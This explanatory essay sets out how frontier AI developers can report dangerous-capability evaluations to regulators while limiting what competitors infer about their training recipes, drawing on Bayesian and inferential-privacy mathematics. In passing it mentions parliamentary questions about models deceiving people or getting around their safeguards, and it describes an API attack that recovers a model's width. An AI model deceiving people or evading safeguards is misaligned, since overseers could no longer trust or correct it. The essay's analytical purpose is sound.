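# Reporting Frontier-Model Evaluations to Regulators While Limiting What Competitors Can Infer

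## What an evaluation report says, and who reads it

Frontier AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and publish some of the results. Governments and the public read these reports to judge how dangerous the models are. Rival developers read them too, and a rival that knows how training choices affect test scores can infer something from the scores about a training method that was expensive to develop.

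Law, policy and mathematics all bear on how much a developer can disclose about a model's dangers while limiting what competitors can infer. Economists and privacy researchers have studied the same mathematical problem for company earnings and other data. They have not worked it out for AI evaluations, so applying their results to AI takes some care.

### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. The evaluations that matter most to regulators concern a handful of dangerous abilities, and developers organise them around thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make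 and use known weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can stand in for the rare experts a team would need to develop new weapons.

To place a model against these thresholds, a developer collects several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a single model released with two levels of safeguards, is a good example. In two long virology tasks, the model had to plan how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish. Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that would get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. It met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, and even Anthropic's lower level of concern requires all ten. Specialists also worked through catastrophic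 scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, the score for saving an expert meaningful time, and one chemist gave it 0.

From this evidence, Anthropic concluded that the model may cross the lower threshold and applied the matching safeguards. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model stays below the higher one. It reached the same verdict on the higher threshold for the successor model, released in November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what number would have changed the verdict (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The yes-or-no answer is a judgement based on many scores, and careful people can disagree about it. The mathematics simplifies this by treating the evaluation result, Y, as a fact, with Y = 1 if the model crosses a danger threshold and Y = 0 if it does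 not.

### System cards and risk reports

Anthropic publishes its results in two kinds of document. One is the system card, which comes out with each new model and describes it. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Most of those pages cover resistance to misuse, honesty, signs of unwanted goals, and ordinary performance at coding, mathematics and office work, rather than weapons.

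A risk report covers the whole company. Anthropic's policy commits it to publishing one every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and any internal models that pose significantly larger risks than those in earlier reports. Besides test results, the report describes the kinds of catastrophe the company considers, the safeguards in force, the estimated remaining risk, and the company's argument that the benefits justify that risk. Test scores could not reveal some of this information. For example, in its August 2026 report, Anthropic admitted that its filters against bioweapons requests had not run on 133 million contractor chats over eleven months, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomed the 186-page report because it included so much that the company was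 not required to disclose.

Anthropic's policy allows the company to redact reports, or remove parts of them before publication, for legal reasons, for public safety, for personal privacy and to protect proprietary information, including training methods. In the first risk report Anthropic issued under the current version of the policy, in February 2026, one line of the table of contents reads only "Appendix redacted".

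### What the readers want

"Regulator" can mean any public body that oversees AI developers, whether or not it can stop them. Some of these bodies rely on what companies write. Anthropic maintains a separate compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and for the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Others, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, run their own tests, though a company can decline to submit a model to the institute. Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026. The British government nonetheless stated in a written answer of 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026) that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment.

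Regulators' questions are fairly clearly about danger. In *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), a House of Commons committee listed possible questions for the four developers, including whether independent testing before release should be compulsory and whether the companies would accept a duty to report serious incidents, such as a model deceiving people or getting around its safeguards. A regulator has little use for a training recipe unless it is part of the evidence.

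A competitor, by contrast, wants to know which data, methods and amount of computing power produced a strong model, so that it can spend its own budget better. It cares whether the model crosses a weapons threshold mainly because the answer is a clue to how the model was made.

The developer wants the regulator to believe its account of the danger, since law, reputation and its own published commitments all depend on that, but it also wants the competitor to learn as little as possible. These aims conflicted sharply in an exchange of letters on 4 December 2026 about METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, found most informative. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the Commons committee the missing material because it could speed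 up other developers, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify the work (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter under the same title (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing such material, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December because his committee "must have access to evidence that allows us to judge the risks". He added that the refusal strengthened the suspicion that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

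A confidential copy might settle that dispute, but it wouldn't help the public, who can read only what competitors can also read.

### The result and the secret

The training choice that a developer wants to keep from competitors is the secret, written S. In practice it could be any of several things:

- The data mix, meaning the proportions of web text, code, scientific papers, machine-written text and so on from which the model learned.
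- The amount of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the successful attempts. Which tasks the developer used matters as much as how many.
- Compute, the quantity of calculation that went into training. It largely determines the cost and gives a clue to the model's size. Anthropic's policy forbids outside reviewers to reveal a model's architecture, cost or size.
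- Methods for drawing out a model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation. For its biology tests Anthropic generally used a version without trained-in refusals and gave it web search, research tools and time to reason. That much is public. The finer details of such methods could help a rival to get more out of its own models.

Developers already disclose much more about test results than about training. The September card has many pages of scores, but its description of training takes up less than a page and amounts to "a proprietary mix" of public web data, other datasets and synthetic data, followed by post-training that shapes the model into an assistant. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in that passage in the November card, although the test results were new. The kinds of data source are public, though their proportions are not. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*,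 an outside assessment of the company's openness, lists crawling, Anthropic's own products, licensing, human annotation and synthetic data.

A report that leaves out training can still reveal something about it, because training produces the results. Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, was weaker at offensive hacking than Anthropic's strongest models, and Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributed this partly to Anthropic having avoided the relevant training. A competitor would reason in reverse, inferring the training choice from the score.

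Sometimes a developer cannot report a score properly without revealing part of how it trained the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 opens with a correction about ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract visual puzzles. The company had first written that it trained only on the puzzles published for training, but it had reshuffled the public training and test puzzles and trained on both. The correction also replaced a chart of scores on the public test puzzles with scores on a separate, semi-private set, on which the company had not trained the model. Readers need the training detail to understand why the change of puzzle set matters.

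### Beliefs, reports and reporting rules

*Inferentially-Private Private Information* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this kind of problem. Its running example is a listed company that has to publish its quarterly earnings. Investors want to know about the company's finances, but an observer can use the same figures to infer something about its business strategy, which the company would rather keep private. The framework can also be applied to AI evaluations, with the evaluation result in place of the earnings and the training recipe in place of the strategy, though the paper does not discuss this case.

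The framework describes readers by their beliefs. A reader's prior is the set of probabilities that the reader assigns to the possible facts before seeing a report. The posterior is the same set of probabilities afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the step from one to the other, and it is easiest to follow in odds. For a competitor who wonders whether the secret is recipe A or recipe B, and who has just seen a report t,

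$$\frac{P(S=A \mid T=t)}{P(S=B \mid T=t)} = \frac{P(T=t \mid S=A)}{P(T=t \mid S=B)} \times \frac{P(S=A)}{P(S=B)}.$$

The right side is the prior odds multiplied by how likely this report was if the developer used A, divided by how likely it was if the developer used B. A report three times as likely under A as under B triples the odds on A, while one equally likely under both leaves the odds unchanged, even if it is informative about other things.

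The report, written T, is whatever the reader sees. It can be a score, a verdict, a 200-page document or a blank page. Economists call it a signal. A reporting rule is the procedure the developer announces in advance for turning the facts into a report. "Publish the result" and "publish nothing" are both reporting rules. A rule can involve chance, so that the same result can lead to different reports, and it can depend on the secret as well as the result. In symbols, it is the set of probabilities P(T | Y, S).

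The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule depends on the developer's whole reporting rule, not just the wording of one report. If a developer publishes only reassuring results, its silence is evidence of bad ones. If it announces its rule in advance, even a randomized report need not deceive readers, because they know how far to discount it.

### Two recipes and one threshold

Suppose a developer has trained a model with one of two recipes, A or B. Recipe A might include a lot of reinforcement learning on laboratory science, and recipe B very little. Outsiders consider the two equally likely. The model crosses the danger threshold with probability 0.8 under recipe A and 0.2 under recipe B. These numbers are hypothetical and were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

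It helps to picture 100 models made in this way:

| | Crosses the threshold (Y = 1) | Does not cross (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Recipe B | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose the developer publishes the plain result, which is that the model crosses the threshold. The regulator, who had given this a probability of 50%, is now certain. Of the 50 models that cross, 40 come from recipe A, so the competitor's confidence in A rises from 50% to 80%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since even odds times 0.8/0.2 is four to one. If the model had stayed below the threshold, the competitor would have become 80% confident in recipe B. With either result, the competitor's chance of identifying the recipe correctly rises from 50% to 80%, even though the report doesn't mention training.

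This calculation assumes the competitor knows the 0.8 and the 0.2. Wang and colleagues likewise assume that the company and its observers have the same knowledge of how the secret relates to the result. That is a strong assumption for AI. A large developer that has tried both recipes on its own models may come close to knowing the numbers, but a newcomer would have only a rough idea of them.

At the opposite extreme, the developer publishes nothing, whatever the result, which leaves the competitor at 50% on the recipe and the regulator at 50% on the danger. The developer could also choose a rule in between, such as announcing that it will report the true result with probability 3/4 and the opposite result with probability 1/4. The report "crosses the threshold" then appears with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65 under recipe A, and with probability 0.35 under recipe B. A competitor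 who sees this report raises its probability of recipe A only to 65%, while the regulator raises its probability of danger to 75%.

This safety report is a poor one because it is wrong one time in four. A rule that takes the recipe into account can give the regulator more information without giving the competitor any more. Still, the example shows that a report can shift the two readers' beliefs by different amounts, depending on the rule the developer chooses. The next question is how much the regulator can still learn about the danger if there is a limit on how far any report may shift the competitor's belief from 50%.

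## What competitors can work out from evaluation results

In the two-recipe example, the competitor knew how often each recipe produces a dangerous model. Real competitors have to estimate these rates from their own training runs, models already on the market and what other developers publish. The worse their estimates, the less a developer risks by publishing.

### From a training choice to a score

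A decision about one kind of training data can change a model's score on a matching test. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test by 9.5 points, from 90.5% to 81%.

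Working backwards is harder, because anyone who saw only the 81% could not tell whether Moonshot had held back a very strong model or had trained a slightly weaker one on everything it had. Telling them apart would require the 90.5%, which only Moonshot could measure. The previous model had scored 33%, so the other improvements together added 57.5 points, about six times the 9.5 points that filtering removed. A competitor would have to know the effect of those improvements very precisely to notice the loss.

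Competitors can learn more from a pattern across several tests than from one score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked whether four measures of capability rose faster around the time reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Three measures sped up, but the fourth, based on the programming test WeirdML V2, kept rising at the same rate. In that test a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests, as one possibility, that developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, competitors could infer from the scores roughly what developers were training for. But developers also began to use more computing power on each answer in the same few months, and the scores do not cleanly separate the effect of that change from the effect of the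 training.

### OpenAI's loss record

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Post-training follows and now relies heavily on reinforcement learning. Almost all the scores in a system card describe the model after both stages.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a record of the first stage alone. It came with an essay by the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, who wants developers to adopt the same measure as a basis for shared safety standards. The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. It is the average, over a text of n tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

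$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

A lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify that.

The record covers 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured all of them on the same text, taken from its own code and kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the points, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The exact factor depends on how one fits the trend. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open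 AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as four to ten times.

Outsiders quickly used loss figures to infer how OpenAI had trained its models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concluded that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compared GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributed much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

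Competitors already knew that o3 was much stronger. Epoch AI's public index, which combines many tests into one scale, puts the two models at about 129 and 147. But competitors could not work out from those scores alone how much of the gain came from a better pretrained model. The loss figures suggest that hardly any of it did, and knowing this would help a company decide how to divide its budget between pretraining and later training.

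The 2026 acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining is an even clearer case. According to Techkoll, the loss record shows a break in trend, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index shows one at that time. Three METR researchers have suggested that models also differ in how well they turn longer output into better answers, which can raise test scores while loss hardly moves. A competitor with only the public indices would have seen no sign of the acceleration.

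A competitor might have learned about the jump in other ways. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous forum user gw argued that public information largely explains the jump. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had described Spud, the model of about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and people in the field widely believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining before then. gw also guessed from the labels on OpenAI's chart that Spud and GPT-6.2 were five to six months apart, long enough for a large training run of three to four months. gw does not claim to be certain, but argues that any other explanation has to do better than this one.

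Neither OpenAI's chart nor METR's calculation reveals the recipe. Researchers often approximate loss with a formula such as

$$L(N,D) = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + e,$$

where N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data and the other letters are constants found by experiment. One value of L cannot determine both N and D. If the loss is 0.5 above its floor e, model size might account for 0.2 of that and data for 0.3, or the other way round. Better data or a better training method can also change the constants. Test scores may not settle the matter either. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models with the same loss but different sizes and amounts of data performed equally well on later tasks, as long as the text corpus, tokenizer and architecture were the same.

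The measurements are also in doubt. OpenAI admits that its test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and loss per token depends on how the text is split.

Anthropic responded twelve days later with its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, noted that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning but can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so competitors cannot tell from the charts which company is ahead.

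### Estimating compute and data from scores

Before any developer published such a record, researchers had studied how ordinary test scores depend on compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores for 77 pretrained models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models built in the same way at different sizes. Three underlying components explained about 97% of the variation in the scores, and the largest, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80% by itself. Within a family, this general ability rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9). If q is ability, C is compute and f is the family, then

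$$q \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f.$$

Ruan and colleagues used relations like this to make forecasts, for example predicting GPT-4's performance as an agent from the scores of weaker models. A competitor would solve the equation for compute instead:

$$\log C \approx \frac{q-\nu_f}{\theta_f}.$$

To estimate a model's training compute from its evaluation results, a competitor needs the model family's constants θ and ν, which describe how efficiently the training recipe turns compute into ability. These constants are part of what the developer is trying to hide. A competitor that thinks the recipe is ten times less efficient than it is will estimate ten times the compute actually used.

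Recipes can differ by far more than that. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published model recipes and public bodies of text, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by 3.7. If the gains multiply, the same score could take about 44 times as much compute with the oldest combination as with the newest. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, far less than a frontier training run, and two leading developers in the same year probably differ less than public recipes six years apart. But if a competitor knows roughly how much compute a developer has, for example from the size of its data centres, an unexpectedly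 high score is evidence of better data or methods.

Scores over time can also reveal when a developer changed its approach. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer used public scores to date a change at Anthropic. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when its reasoning models appeared, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attribute the later acceleration to AI agents helping with Anthropic's research. The writer asks why it could not instead be the result of Anthropic's own move to large-scale reinforcement learning. The public scores fit both explanations, which would mean very different things to a competitor.

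### Inference through access to the model

Competitors can learn much more precise details by examining a model or the files that come with it. Two papers from 2024 showed how to do this without an evaluation report.

*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate the mix of languages and code in a tokenizer's training text from the tokenizer itself. A common kind of tokenizer starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins whichever neighbouring pair is most frequent in its training text, so its list of joins shows which pair was most common at each step. Hayase and colleagues counted the same pairs in samples of English, other languages and code, then solved for the proportions that would have produced the list. They estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and that about 60% of the text used for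 GPT-3.5's was code. The model's own training text may have a different mix, but the tokenizer's mix is a good clue to it. If a developer publishes its tokenizer, competitors can use this method however carefully the developer redacts its reports.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes how an outsider can find a model's width using only paid access through an API. At each step, a model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state, where h is the model's width. It then multiplies this list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. There may be 100,000 scores, but they depend on only h numbers, so an outsider can find h by collecting the scores for many prompts and counting how many of the resulting lists are linearly independent. For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered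 the final matrices of two small OpenAI models and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not publish it. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

A developer can defend against this kind of inference by limiting what its products return, but not by editing a report. Outsiders with access to the products also measure most ordinary abilities themselves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's own tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and Epoch AI publishes scores for well over a hundred models, many with error ranges. A competitor can run the same tests privately and may combine a report with tests it runs later.

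Only the information a report adds to what competitors can already find out should count as a leak. An ordinary coding score for a model on sale adds almost nothing. A report reveals much more that competitors cannot measure if it includes results for unreleased models and intermediate versions, scores broken down by training stage, data on how staff use the models, or details of the tests.

### What each part of a report may reveal

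Competitors can test a released model themselves, but this is only partly true for dangerous abilities. Anthropic generally runs its biology tests on a version of the model without trained-in refusals, which customers cannot use. A published virology score may therefore be the only good measurement a competitor sees, and it could hint at how much biology the developer put into training. Moonshot's filtered model is good evidence that scores can be linked to training content, though it concerns hacking, not biology.

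A yes-or-no verdict on whether a model crosses a danger threshold reveals less than the scores behind it. A competitor can use the verdict only to judge which recipes are more likely to produce a "yes", and most developers' models may get the same answer. The verdict is more useful to a competitor who already suspects that the developer used one of two very different recipes, as in the example with A and B.

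Results for unreleased models show competitors how far ahead a developer is. Even after Anthropic's redactions, METR's November assessment of the company charted several such models under labels like "Model 2". Within days, dprkay (2026) tried to identify them in *dprkay's Shortform*. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each had the same date as a public model, so dprkay inferred that each pair were different versions built on the same pretrained model. The scores in a pair differed by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the trend shown. dprkay also guessed from Model 4's timing and high score that it belonged to Anthropic's Mythos line. Only Anthropic can say whether these guesses are right, but they show how much readers can attempt to work out from a few dates and scores without names. Even if the guesses are all correct, they reveal the company's schedule and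 progress but very little about its methods.

The best evidence of leakage concerns scores by training stage. Outsiders learned from OpenAI's loss record where the company's gains had come from, which they had not learned from finished-model scores. Scores for intermediate versions could be just as useful to competitors. If a developer reported a model's hacking score at several points during reinforcement learning, a competitor could see how quickly the returns diminish and decide how much to spend on its own reinforcement learning. A regulator might want the same figures to see how fast a danger is growing.

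Competitors can use data on internal productivity to judge how much a developer's models help with its own research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task horizons from public tests with horizons based on figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. A task horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, the horizon people would extrapolate from public tests was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A competitor relying on the public tests could have badly overestimated how much the models were helping OpenAI's staff. The internal figures are strong evidence about how useful the models are, but they reveal little about how the models were trained.

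Sometimes a report describes training directly, so competitors do not have to infer it. Assessing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that it had found "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives" compared with earlier models. A regulator can use that statement to help justify carrying over conclusions from older tests. Competitors can also learn from it that OpenAI had probably improved the model without radically changing its design. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before METR published it, so the company presumably thought the disclosure harmless.

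If a report explains which tools, prompts and number of attempts got the best performance out of a model, a competitor can copy them the same day. It is unclear how much this would help, since developers all work on such techniques and may have found the same ones. But a regulator needs some of this detail, because a low score may only mean that the testers did not try very hard.

### How much scores reveal on their own

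A sceptic can use much of this evidence to argue that developers have little to fear from publishing final scores. Very different recipes can produce the same score. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 and Claude Opus 5 at 161.6, each plus or minus about three points, so its index cannot distinguish between these models from two rival companies. Long lists of scores may not help competitors much either. If three components explain 97% of the variation among standard tests, as Ruan and colleagues found, most of the numbers in a 200-page system card are redundant.

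A competitor's ignorance of how training affects results also protects the developer. Suppose the competitor in the two-recipe example thinks there is an even chance that the recipe makes no difference, in which case a model would cross the threshold half the time with either recipe. It then puts the probability of a crossing at 0.65 under recipe A (halfway between 0.8 and 0.5) and 0.35 under recipe B. When the developer publishes that the model crossed the threshold, the competitor's confidence in A rises from 50% to 65% rather than 80%. Its uncertainty hides which recipe the developer used as well as the random errors did earlier, and the regulator still gets the true result.

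This argument is weakest for the most dangerous readers, who are also the best informed. Most of the people quoted here reasoned from public data, but another frontier developer has trained many models and can look up what happened when it changed its own data or reinforcement learning. It also doesn't have to reconstruct the whole recipe. If it is choosing between two expensive experiments, a shift from 50% to 65% confidence in one of them may be enough to decide which to run first. Ruan and colleagues studied general knowledge, reasoning and programming, whereas regulators care about specialised tests of dangerous abilities, where a narrow choice of data can have a large effect, as it did for Moonshot.

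A developer could measure how much an evaluation report reveals by giving it to experienced outside researchers, asking them which of several training recipes produced the model and checking their answers. None of the studies described here did this, so for reports that contain only final scores, both the sceptic and the worried developer are relying largely on judgement.

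## Measuring what the regulator gains and what the competitor learns

Before a developer can promise to limit what its reports reveal, it has to decide how to measure that. It also needs a way to compare how useful reports are to a regulator, since a blank report would leak nothing but be useless. Economists and statisticians have had a standard way to compare usefulness since the 1950s. They have several measures of leakage, which can give very different results for the same report.

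### How useful a report is to a regulator

Suppose someone takes a finished report and makes a second one from it by rounding scores, removing pages or changing some answers at random. If that person uses no other knowledge of the model, the second report is a garbling of the first. The rule from the two-recipe example, which gives the true result with probability 3/4, is a garbling of plain publication, because anyone who has the plain result could imitate the rule by reversing one answer in four at random. In symbols, T₂ is a garbling of T₁ if

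$$P(T_2=t_2 \mid Y=y) = \sum_{t_1} M(t_2 \mid t_1)\, P(T_1=t_1 \mid Y=y),$$

where the probabilities M do not depend on y. The Blackwell order, which takes its name from the statistician David Blackwell, ranks T₁ as more informative than T₂ if such an M exists.

This may look like a narrow way to compare reports, but it agrees with two others. When the evaluation result is a plain yes or no, the following statements are equivalent:

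1. T₂ is a garbling of T₁.
2. T₁ spreads the regulator's posterior probabilities of danger more widely than T₂ does, around the same average.
3. Whatever decision the regulator faces, it does at least as well on average with T₁ as with T₂.

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) proved the equivalence for two possible states of the world, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) proved it in general.

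In the two-recipe example, plain publication leaves the regulator at 0% or 100%, and the noisy rule leaves it at 25% or 75%. Both pairs average 50%. To get from the noisy rule's 75% to the plain result, the regulator moves up to 100% three times in four and down to 0% one time in four, which again averages 75%. Statisticians call this a mean-preserving spread. It helps the regulator because the best payoff it can expect at a probability q of danger is

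$$u(q) = \max_a \{\, q\, r(1,a) + (1-q)\, r(0,a) \,\},$$

where r(y, a) is the payoff from action a when the result is y. The maximum of several straight lines is a convex function, and spreading out q can only raise the average of a convex function.

A garbled report can't be better than the original for any decision, because a regulator with the original could add the noise itself. Conversely, if T₁ is at least as good as T₂ for every decision, then T₂ is a garbling of T₁. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) proves this with a game between two players. One player chooses a decision rule for someone who sees T₂, and the other chooses how to garble T₁ before the same rule is applied to it. When T₁ is at least as good for every decision, the second player has a single garbling that does at least as well as T₂ against every rule. That garbling must match T₂ exactly, because if it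 produced some report more often than T₂ does in one state, the first player could win by attaching a loss to just that report and state.

A more informative report is sometimes no more useful to a regulator. Suppose a regulator imposes a low-burden safeguard whenever the probability of danger exceeds 20%. Under the noisy rule, that probability is either 25% or 75% after a report, so the regulator imposes the safeguard either way and gains nothing from the report. Plain publication would let it exempt the safe models. A regulator that acts only above 50% gains from both rules, but more from plain publication.

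### Reports that cannot be ranked

Many pairs of reports have no ranking at all. Consider two reporting rules for a model that is dangerous with probability 50%:

- An alarm rule announces "dangerous" for half of the dangerous models and "no finding" for all the others. The regulator's probability of danger becomes 100% or 33%.
- An all-clear rule announces "safe" for half of the safe models and "no finding" for all the others. The probability becomes 0% or 67%.

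The regulator with the cheap safeguard and the 20% threshold learns nothing useful from the alarm rule, since it would act at 33% anyway, but the all-clear rule lets it spare a quarter of all models. A regulator that would order a product off the market only above 80% can use the alarm rule but would never act under the all-clear rule. So neither rule is a garbling of the other. Blackwell's 1951 paper gives a test for reports with two possible outcomes, under which one report is more informative than another only if its lower posterior is at least as low and its higher posterior at least as high.

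Pairs of reports that Blackwell's order can't rank are common. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls the order "quite demanding" and proposes a looser one that ranks more pairs. The looser order may help a regulator choose between two existing reports. The strict order has an advantage for designing a report, though, because a report at the top of it is best for every regulator, so the developer doesn't need to know what decision each of them faces.

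### Limits on what a competitor learns

The strictest limit on leakage is perfect privacy, where the report is statistically independent of the secret, so reading it doesn't change a competitor's beliefs about the recipe. *Private Private Information* (He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz, 2021) gives the example of a recommender who wants to tell an employer whether a job applicant is qualified without revealing anything about the applicant's age. If age and qualification are correlated, a truthful report would reveal something about age. The paper shows that perfect privacy is the same condition as statistical parity, a fairness rule under which each age group receives each recommendation at the same rate. In the two-recipe example with 100 models, if 25 of the 50 models from recipe A are reported as "high risk", then 25 of the 50 from recipe B must be too.

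Adding noise without looking at the recipe cannot achieve this. If the chance of a report depends only on the result, then

$$P(t \mid A) - P(t \mid B) = (0.8 - 0.2)\,[\,P(t \mid Y=1) - P(t \mid Y=0)\,].$$

The left side is zero only if the bracket is zero, in which case the report also reveals nothing about danger. So a reporting rule can be both private and useful only if it takes the secret into account.

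A developer may be willing to let competitors learn a little. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, defined a limit with an adjustable strength, ε, building on a proposal that Tore Dalenius made in the 1970s. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, a rule is ε-inferentially private if, for every report t and every two values s₁ and s₂ of the secret,

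$$\frac{P(S=s_1 \mid T=t)}{P(S=s_2 \mid T=t)} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \frac{P(S=s_1)}{P(S=s_2)}.$$

No report may multiply the odds between two recipes by more than e^ε. By Bayes' rule, this is equivalent to a limit on the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(T=t \mid S=s_1)}{P(T=t \mid S=s_2)} \le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

Since s₁ and s₂ can swap places, the odds can't fall by more than the same factor either. Setting ε = 0 gives perfect privacy. The second form is easier to check because it doesn't involve the competitor's prior beliefs about the recipe. The same limit applies to two competitors with different priors if they have the same knowledge of how each recipe affects results.

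In the example, plain publication has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the smallest ε it satisfies is ln 4, or about 1.39. The noisy rule has a ratio of 0.65/0.35, which gives ε ≈ 0.62.

A garbling of a permitted report is also permitted. Its probability under each recipe is a weighted sum of the original reports' probabilities, with the same weights for every recipe, so the ratio stays within the limit. *Privacy-Constrained Signals* (Xu and Zhao, 2025) considers this a property any reasonable privacy limit should have. Once a developer has checked a full report, anyone can write a summary from that report alone without a second check.

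Together, the two measures define the goal, which is to find a Blackwell-optimal rule, meaning a permitted rule such that no other permitted rule is more informative about the danger. There could be several such rules because some reports cannot be ranked, but He and colleagues found that for a yes-or-no result under perfect privacy, a single rule is more informative than every other permitted rule.

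### What ε means for a competitor's beliefs

A competitor who gives a recipe probability p before reading a report can give it at most

$$\frac{p\,e^{\varepsilon}}{1-p+p\,e^{\varepsilon}}$$

afterwards. This holds for any number of possible recipes, because the limit applies to each pair and therefore also to the odds of one recipe against all the others together.

| ε | Odds rise at most | From 10% | From 50% | From 90% |
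|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 10.9% | 52.5% | 90.9% |
| ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 2 times | 18.2% | 66.7% | 94.7% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 23.2% | 73.1% | 96.1% |
| ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 4 times | 30.8% | 80.0% | 97.3% |
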